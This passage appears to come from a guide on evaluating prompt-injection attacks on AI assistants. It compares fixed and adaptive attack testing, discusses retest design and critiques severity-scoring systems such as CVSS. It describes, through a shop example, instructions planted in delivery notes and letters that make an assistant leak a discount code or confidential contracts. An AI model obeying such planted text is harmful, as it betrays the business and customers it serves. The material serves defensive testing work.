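A fixed test replays prompts that somebody wrote earlier, usually for another system, while an adaptive tester changes the attack based on how the system being tested responds. The two methods can produce very different results.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack worked 11% of the time. Testers also developed attacks for the new version, and the strongest of these worked 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used to develop it. An owner who had only replayed the old attacks would have thought the update had nearly solved the problem.

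That model dates from 2024, but later work shows the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences and raised the attack success rate above 90% for most of them, although the originally reported rates were near zero for most of the 12. In Franco's 2026 tests, fixed templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, while attacks with revised prompts reached 8.52% and 5.02%.

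Some comparisons can exaggerate the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success rates on fixed attacks had rates of up to 50.0% on adaptive ones. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a "vulnerable subset" of 40. If those 40 were easier to attack from the start, some of the increase came from the choice of cases.

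Adapting the prompts doesn't always help the attacker. According to *AgentCanary* (2026), revised prompts sometimes made a model more cautious. An adaptive attack can also fail because the testers' method was poor. In *RAISED* (2026), an automated attack made no progress against most of the models and defences, but the researchers didn't count this as a success for their defence, since a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

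Competitions show what many people can do when they are free to adapt. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box held in September 2025, with 504 registrants. In its 11 challenges, players had to extract protected data from an AI application or make it produce a wrong result. Of the 217 active players, 98.2% solved the first challenge and 34.1% solved the last, which had several layers of defence.

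"Active" means that a player solved at least one challenge. Since the first challenge was also the easiest, this definition almost guarantees a success rate close to 100% on it. Of all registrants, 42.3% solved the first challenge and 14.7% solved the last. Some of the others may have tried and failed, and some may never have started. The 34.1% success rate on the last challenge also counts 47 active players who never opened it. Of the 170 who did, 43.5% solved it.

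The contest shows that simple safeguards do little to stop motivated people. Half the active players solved their first challenge within about 20 minutes of opening one. The layered defences were beaten by 74 people, and for a real product those people would matter more than the 96 who tried and failed.

The percentages don't show how likely a typical customer or criminal is to succeed. The players had chosen to enter, knew that each challenge had a solution and risked nothing by trying, which would all raise their success rate above that of ordinary customers. But a criminal after real money might spend months on one target, while the contest lasted ten days. The mix of challenges also affects the averages. Bozdemir and colleagues report that players succeeded more often at manipulating outputs (82.5%) than at extracting data (74.6%), but only two challenges involved manipulating outputs,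 while nine involved extracting data. Leaving out the last of those nine would raise the average for extracting data to about 80%.

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe was much larger, with 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputation couldn't influence which ones people attacked. But participants chose how much effort to put into each target, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. The 0.5% also counts beginners' failed attempts, so it doesn't measure how likely an expert's attack is to work.

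When the organisers replayed attacks from this competition, the results depended on which model the prompts were made for, as in PromptRobust. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A list of prompts collected from weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost perfect. Many attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the model they had beaten, so one failed replay doesn't show that a developer has fixed anything.

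CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions partly because newer models increasingly withstand known attacks. The lamp shop can't recruit 464 participants, as that competition did, but it could give a second tester two days to attack the repaired assistant without first showing them the old list of probes.

### Keeping and changing parts of a retest

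A retest has to answer two questions that need different designs. To find out whether a fix or update changed anything, the tester should repeat the old test exactly. To find out whether an attacker can still get through, the tester needs new attacks. *RADE* (2026) accordingly recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh one. For the permanent set, it defines the drift between two versions as

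$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

$x$ is a request from the set $\mathcal{D}$, and $g_t(x)$ is the kind of outcome that version $t$ produces, such as an answer or a refusal. The drift is the share of requests for which the kind of outcome changes. It doesn't measure whether the change is an improvement, and it doesn't count changes in an answer's content when both versions answer.

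Random variation can also look like drift when nothing has changed. Suppose a delivery note gets the code from the lamp shop's assistant 60% of the time, both before and after an update. If the tester tries it once on each version, the outcomes will differ 48% of the time ($0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6$). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, like the two runs with the old template in the translation example. The shop's tester should do both runs on the old version before the update, because it may not be available afterwards.

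The table sets out what each part of the lamp shop's retest should keep and what it should change.

| Item | Repeating the old test | Looking for new failures |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and delivery notes | The same 1,000 | New ones, revised in response to the assistant's replies |
| Attacking model, if any | The same version | The strongest available, tried on the old assistant too if possible |
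| Number of tries | The same for every wording | A limit that the tester sets in advance and reports |
| Settings and interface | Identical, apart from the fix or update | The live website as well as the copy |
| Judge | The same search for the code | A new check for each new kind of failure |

Testers can easily neglect the choice of which failures to look for. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) points out that a test can try many instructions meant to produce a few chosen outcomes and leave other harmful outcomes unexplored. For example, an attack might change one important fact in an answer but leave most of it intact.

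This matters particularly for the lamp shop because its developer removed the code from the prompt. The old search won't find the code in any of the 1,000 responses, even if the assistant still obeys every delivery note. To detect that, the tester needs notes written to make the assistant do something else, such as give the wrong delivery date, and a judge that compares the date in each reply with the one in the order.

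## Turning findings into severity scores

The lamp shop's developer can't fix every finding at once and has to decide where to start. Testers usually help by giving each finding a severity score, most often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Medium severity starts at 4, high at 7, and critical at 9. But two findings about a language model can get the same score even though a shopkeeper would treat them differently.

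### What CVSS 3.1 rates

CVSS belongs to FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a US non-profit. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* describes three groups of ratings. The Base group covers qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and for every user. The Temporal group covers qualities that change over time, such as whether a fix exists, and the Environmental group covers those specific to one user's setting.

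The Base group has eight fields. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether anyone besides the attacker has to act. Three describe the damage to confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (information becomes wrong) and availability (the system stops working). The eighth, called scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

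The tester picks a value for each field, and each value has a numerical weight. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows how to combine them. If the scope doesn't change, the Base score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

$$\text{Exploitability}=8.22\times AV\times AC\times PR\times UI$$

$$\text{Impact}=6.42\times\big[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\big]$$

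$AV$, $AC$, $PR$ and $UI$ are the weights for attack vector, attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction. $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the weights for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Suppose the shop's translation assistant processes letters automatically as they arrive. A customer includes the question about crows in a letter, and the assistant answers it instead of translating it. The customer needs only internet access and a simple trick, without any special privileges, and nobody at the shop has to click anything. One sentence of the translation is wrong, so the integrity impact is low.

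Suppose the assistant can also open the shop's confidential files and sends each customer an automatic acknowledgement. A planted sentence makes it copy a supplier's contract into the acknowledgement. The model makes the same mistake as before, but the confidentiality impact is high and there is no integrity impact.

| Step | Answers a planted question | Exposes confidential files |
|---|---|---|
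| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41 | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 |
| Base score | 5.3 (medium) | 7.5 (high) |

CVSS therefore does respond to what an application allows a confused model to do, which is David C's main concern.

The scores also depend on judgement. If an employee has to paste each letter into the assistant, a tester could reasonably say that the attack requires user interaction. That lowers the weight for that field from 0.85 to 0.62 and the two scores to 4.3 and 6.5, so the second is no longer rated high.

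A tester would probably rate disclosure of the support assistant's discount code as a low confidentiality impact, because the code is a small secret. A low confidentiality impact has the same weight as a low integrity impact, so the score is again 5.3. The shop loses money when strangers use the code, whereas it loses perhaps five minutes when the translator talks about crows, but the Base group doesn't measure financial loss.

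### How often an attack works

The equations have no term for the probability that an attack succeeds. A planted instruction that works 60% of the time gets the same score as one that works 1% of the time, if everything else is equal. The Temporal group doesn't account for success rate either, because its three fields cover the maturity of the attack code, the available remedies and confidence in the report.

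A tester might rate the complexity of an unreliable attack as high, which would lower the two scores above to 3.7 and 5.9. But attack complexity can only be low or high, so the tester would have to choose an arbitrary success rate to separate them. Two testers who chose different cut-offs could give identical results different scores.

Leaving frequency out is defensible. FIRST's revised *User Guide* for version 3.1 tells scorers to assume the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target's weaknesses, including its general configuration and default defences. Such an attacker would know the best wording and could keep trying, so a low success rate per attempt would offer little protection.

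This defence works less well when each attempt costs money. An attacker who uses delivery notes needs a new order for each try. One or two orders will usually be enough if a note works 60% of the time, but a note that works 1% of the time will take 100 orders on average, which would cost more than any discount code is worth.

### Who knows the answers

Cisco's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Q & A* explains that the vendor or originator computes the Base score and doesn't expect it to change after publication. Users fill in the Environmental fields. FIRST's *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, which covers an older version, says this is because users can best assess the impact in their own environments.

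This division of labour suits a language model less well than a program that thousands of companies install in the same form. The model's developer knows that planted instructions sometimes work but can't predict whether the result will be a sentence about crows or a leaked contract. The lamp shop knows the consequence, but only for its own assistant. Almost all of the difference between 5.3 and 7.5 therefore depends on the setting, although CVSS places it in the group of metrics meant to be the same for everyone. An unannounced model update can also change how the assistant behaves while the published score stays the same.

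Version 4.0 keeps the scale from 0 to 10. According to its specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, scoring starts from the worst case for both the current threat and the user's environment, and the scorer can then adjust the score with better information. An organization that leaves the threat and environment fields blank therefore gets the highest score its Base values allow.

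Version 4.0 also has Supplemental metrics, which FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) lists as safety, automatable, provider urgency, recovery, value density and vulnerability response effort. Safety and automatable would be useful for language models, because a tester could record that a harmful answer could injure someone or that a program can carry out the attack. But Supplemental metrics don't change the score, and none of the six records how often an attack works. The guide also describes a framework for extensions, so testers could agree on their own success-rate field.

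### Fifty-six attacks and four systems

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, examined whether CVSS and three other systems can tell attacks on language models apart. They chose eight published attacks of each of seven types:

- jailbreaks that require access to the model's internal workings
- jailbreaks that don't
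- prompt injections
- evasion attacks, which alter a text so that a model misclassifies it
- model extraction, which recovers training data, hidden prompts or a copy of the model
- model inference, which reveals whether a particular text was in the training data
- poisoning and backdoors, which mostly corrupt the model's training

One study of leaked personal information appears under both extraction and inference, so the 56 attacks come from 55 publications.

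They used CVSS 3.1, which was still more common than 4.0. DREAD, which Microsoft developed, averages five ratings from 1 to 10: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating has 15 factors, including financial and reputational damage, and multiplies likelihood by impact. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a score. The user follows the tree to one of four instructions about when to fix a flaw: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate.

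Rating 56 attacks on four systems would have taken experts months, so Mansour Bahar and Wazan had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI do it. They reviewed the models' reasoning, questioned answers that seemed mistaken, and averaged the three ratings for each factor. The table shows the range of final results, counted from the ratings in the paper.

| System | What the rater supplies | Results for the 56 attacks |
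|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Five ratings from 1 to 10 | 5.6 to 8.0 |
| CVSS 3.1 | Eight choices from fixed lists | 5.3 to 9.3: 22 medium, 32 high, 2 critical |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Fifteen ratings from 1 to 10 | 1.9 to 4.9, after dividing the product by ten |
| SSVC | Choices about exploitation, usefulness to the attacker and impact | 47 immediate, 8 scheduled, 1 defer |

Their main analysis concerns the individual factors. For numerical ratings, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation $\sigma$ divided by the mean $\bar{x}$. For choices from a list, they calculated entropy, where $p_i$ is the share of attacks with the $i$-th value:

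$$\mathrm{CV}=\frac{\sigma}{\bar{x}}\qquad\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The eight prompt injections have damage ratings of 7 or 8, with a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the coefficient of variation is 6.7%. Entropy is 0 if all eight attacks have the same value and 1 if they split evenly between two. Seven of the eight poisoning attacks work over a network and one requires local access, so their entropy is 0.54.

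Most factors varied little within each type of attack. DREAD's damage rating had a coefficient below 10% for five of the seven types, and most of the OWASP factors for attackers' skill, motivation and opportunity were similar. In CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks had "network" as the attack vector. Mansour Bahar and Wazan thought attack complexity was the only CVSS field that varied enough to be useful. They concluded that existing systems are inadequate for attacks on language models, because the factors hardly distinguish one attack from another.

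Of the ratings in the four systems, DREAD's reproducibility rating is the closest to a success rate, and it generally varied more than the other DREAD ratings. The paper gives the rating's largest coefficient of variation as 21.1%, for prompt injection, but this seems to be an error. The eight ratings have a standard deviation of 1.17, not the printed 1.66, so the coefficient should be 14.8%. Reproducibility counts for only a fifth of the DREAD score, so a drop from 10 to 1 would lower the score by 1.8 points.

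### Where the low variation comes from

If eight attacks are about equally serious, a good scale should give them similar scores. Low variation is therefore a fault in the scale only if the attacks differ in severity, and the study has no independent measure of severity. Low variation also has at least three other possible causes.

Llama gave seven of the eight jailbreaks that require access to the model's internals identical CVSS ratings, each with a score of 7.4. GPT-4o's scores for the same eight attacks ranged from 7.2 to 9.3, so CVSS evidently allowed more distinctions than Llama made. Mansour Bahar and Wazan noticed that the models tended to reuse earlier values, and when they asked GPT-4o for distinct ratings of two attacks, it changed some of its numbers. Asking for distinct ratings produces more variation, but it doesn't show that the new numbers are right.

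The scores often varied more between raters than between attacks. For the first jailbreak, the three models' CVSS scores were 8.7, 7.4 and 5.9, and the merged score was 7.5. GPT-4o rated confidentiality "high" for all eight jailbreaks in this group, while the other two models rated it "none". The merged rating was "low" every time, although no model had given that rating. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the fields and then calculated a new score from them, so for two of these attacks the merged score of 8.5 was higher than any rater's own score.

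The attacks come from published research, so nearly all have a working demonstration, and the SSVC exploitation field can hardly vary. Variation was also measured within each attack type, where attacks resemble each other by design. All eight extraction attacks have a high confidentiality impact, and all eight evasion attacks have none. The ratings sensibly distinguish the two types, but the entropy within each is zero. Pooling all 56 confidentiality ratings instead gives an entropy of 1.41, close to the maximum of 1.58 for a field with three values.

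The coefficient of variation can also exaggerate small differences when the mean is close to zero. The largest coefficient reported in the study, 82.7%, is for the effect of evasion attacks on availability, where every rating was 0 or 1 out of 10. (The coefficient calculated from those ratings is actually 57.7%.) The damage ratings for the same attacks ranged from 6 to 9 and had a coefficient of 13.5%.

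To check their method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the three models rate nine known software flaws that already had human-checked ratings. The CVSS ratings matched completely for seven of them. For one of the other two, the models disagreed with the official rating only on the privileges an attacker needs, but that difference would raise the score from 7.2 to 9.8. The SSVC ratings matched completely for only one flaw, and nine of the 36 values differed. Mansour Bahar and Wazan describe the results as closely aligned and attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original ratings, which may explain why two flaws were no longer under active attack.

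Nine flaws are a small sample, and none is an attack on a language model. The official ratings had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Good agreement with those ratings is therefore weak evidence of how well the models would rate a new jailbreak.

The final scores also need some caution, because some don't match the CVSS ratings printed for them. The ratings for one jailbreak give a score of 5.8, but the paper prints 7.2. For another, they give 3.7, but the paper prints 5.4. Most of the other scores match their ratings.

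The raters' contradictions may be better evidence for the paper's conclusion than the low variation. In CVSS, the merged ratings for one automated jailbreak are high for impact on integrity and low for impact on confidentiality. In the OWASP Risk Rating, the same jailbreak gets 8 out of 10 for confidentiality and 1 for integrity. The raters may have been careless, but these categories also fit jailbreaks poorly, because a model can write something it was trained to refuse without leaking a secret, corrupting a record or ceasing to work. Mansour Bahar and Wazan make a sound argument that future systems should instead have fields for consequences such as misinformation, harmful text and loss of trust, even if their statistics don't prove it.

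### Why testers score anyway

A company can use severity scores to rank findings and set repair deadlines, such as one month for anything rated high. Scores also give the person who tests the chatbot and the person who maintains the web server a common scale for discussing problems. If findings about language models had no scores, a busy security team might well leave them until last.

A score only helps with ordering if it separates the findings, though. The SSVC ratings in the study put 47 of 56 attacks in the most urgent category, which would leave a developer almost where they started. CVSS did better. It divided the eight prompt injections into five medium, two high and one critical. But the systems disagreed about which was the worst:

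| Prompt injection | DREAD | CVSS | OWASP Risk Rating | SSVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated, works widely | 8.0 | 9.3 (critical) | 3.8 (high) | Immediate |
| Planted in training, active under a set condition | 7.2 | 6.9 (medium) | 4.4 (critical) | Immediate |
| False chat history | 6.2 | 5.9 (medium) | 2.6 (medium) | Defer |
| Aimed at a model that judges other models | 6.2 | 6.5 (medium) | 1.9 (medium) | Immediate |

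A company that fixed critical findings first would start with a different attack depending on the system it used.

Cutoffs also let a tiny difference in scores change a label. Two of the prompt injections have the same OWASP impact ratings except for privacy violation, where one gets 7 and the other 6. The first attack's average impact is therefore just above 6, where high impact begins, and the second's is just below it. As a result, the first attack is rated critical and the second only high. No tester can judge privacy violation precisely enough to justify giving the two attacks different severities.

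A severity score is of little use as a common language if the people receiving the report don't accept the finding. According to the person who reproduced the Google Translate fault in 2026, Google's bug bounty rules excluded prompt injection, so a high CVSS score wouldn't have made the fault eligible. OWASP's incident data also showed that public vulnerability databases offer few examples for comparison.

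### Scores designed for AI

Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest adding success rates to future scoring systems, while acknowledging that these rates are hard to measure. Simply multiplying severity by the success rate gives bad results. Suppose the attack on the confidential files works 5% of the time. Its score would fall from 7.5 to about 0.4, while the score for the discount code attack, with a 60% success rate, would fall from 5.3 to 3.2. Yet an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would get the files more than 99% of the time. A score should therefore include a success rate only if it also specifies how many attempts the attacker can make.

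OWASP is developing a different approach for AI agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced the current version in March 2026. The system starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it using ten factors that can amplify an agent's risk, a multiplier for the current threat, and a factor for existing protections. Spektion, a security vendor, says the final score reflects what an agent can do and access in a particular environment.

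That would help separate the two translation assistants, since only one can open files. But the starting score still requires the judgements described above. In Spektion's account, that score comes from a published CVE, an entry in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. The lamp shop's finding concerns one company's private assistant, so it probably wouldn't have an entry, and the tester would have to work out the CVSS score themselves.

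Averaging or multiplying the ratings is also open to question, because it assumes equal steps between them. The ratings are ordinal, meaning that they only give an order, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. OWASP's document includes a caveat about this, which also applies to DREAD.

The document lists ten agent risks in descending order of severity, as judged by OWASP's experts. Tool misuse comes first and the manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions comes last, but in OWASP's list for language model applications, prompt injection comes first. The two lists cover different systems, but much of the difference probably comes from how OWASP divides up the risks. One example under tool misuse is an agent with high privileges that deletes files after a prompt injection, which OWASP classifies by the damage rather than by the planted instruction that caused it.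 OWASP acknowledges that the ten risks overlap, so a tester could have several entries to choose from for a single weakness.

Some testing tools now assign a severity to each finding automatically. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe one from their company, Dreadnode, that also collects the results on a dashboard. In a test of Meta's Llama Scout, about 85% of attacks succeeded, and the worst finding scored 1.0, which the tool labels critical. This saves work, and users can still look up the individual prompts behind a rating. But the test targeted a model rather than a finished product, so the label can't reflect which files or tools an attacker would reach through a particular application.

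### A score or a description

A tester can report the conditions, frequency and consequence of each failure separately instead of giving one overall score. Suppose the shop has three findings. The figures for the support assistant come from the original test, and the other two frequencies are invented.

| | Support assistant reveals the discount code | Translator answers a planted question | Translator leaves out a refund deadline |
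|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 Base score | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 or 7.5 |
| Conditions | The attacker places an order and writes an instruction in the delivery note | The sender plants an instruction in a letter | The sender plants an instruction in a letter |
| Frequency | 60 of 100 responses, with 16 of 20 wordings | 30 of 100 responses | 2 of 100 responses |
| Consequence | Strangers get a discount and can share the code | Staff see an odd sentence and ask for a new translation | Staff miss the deadline and may lose a dispute |

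The third finding has two possible scores because testers could disagree about whether a missing deadline has a low or high impact on integrity. If they choose "low", all three findings have the same score, and the developer can't tell from the scores which to fix first. The descriptions of the findings are more useful. The discount code is urgent because the attack is easy and often works. The planted question can wait. The missing deadline is rare, but nobody at the shop would notice it, so the shop might have someone who reads German check any letter about a refund.

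Descriptions take longer to read, and a company with 500 findings can't discuss each one. Even with descriptions, someone still has to weigh a frequent nuisance against a rare loss, but the owner can do that better than a formula can because they know what a discount or a lost dispute costs.

The tester can put both in the report. The CVSS score goes into the shop's tracking software with the eight choices behind it, so that anyone who disagrees with one can recalculate the score. Next to the score, the tester records the number of attempts and failures and describes the consequence in a sentence that the shop's owner can understand without knowing CVSS.
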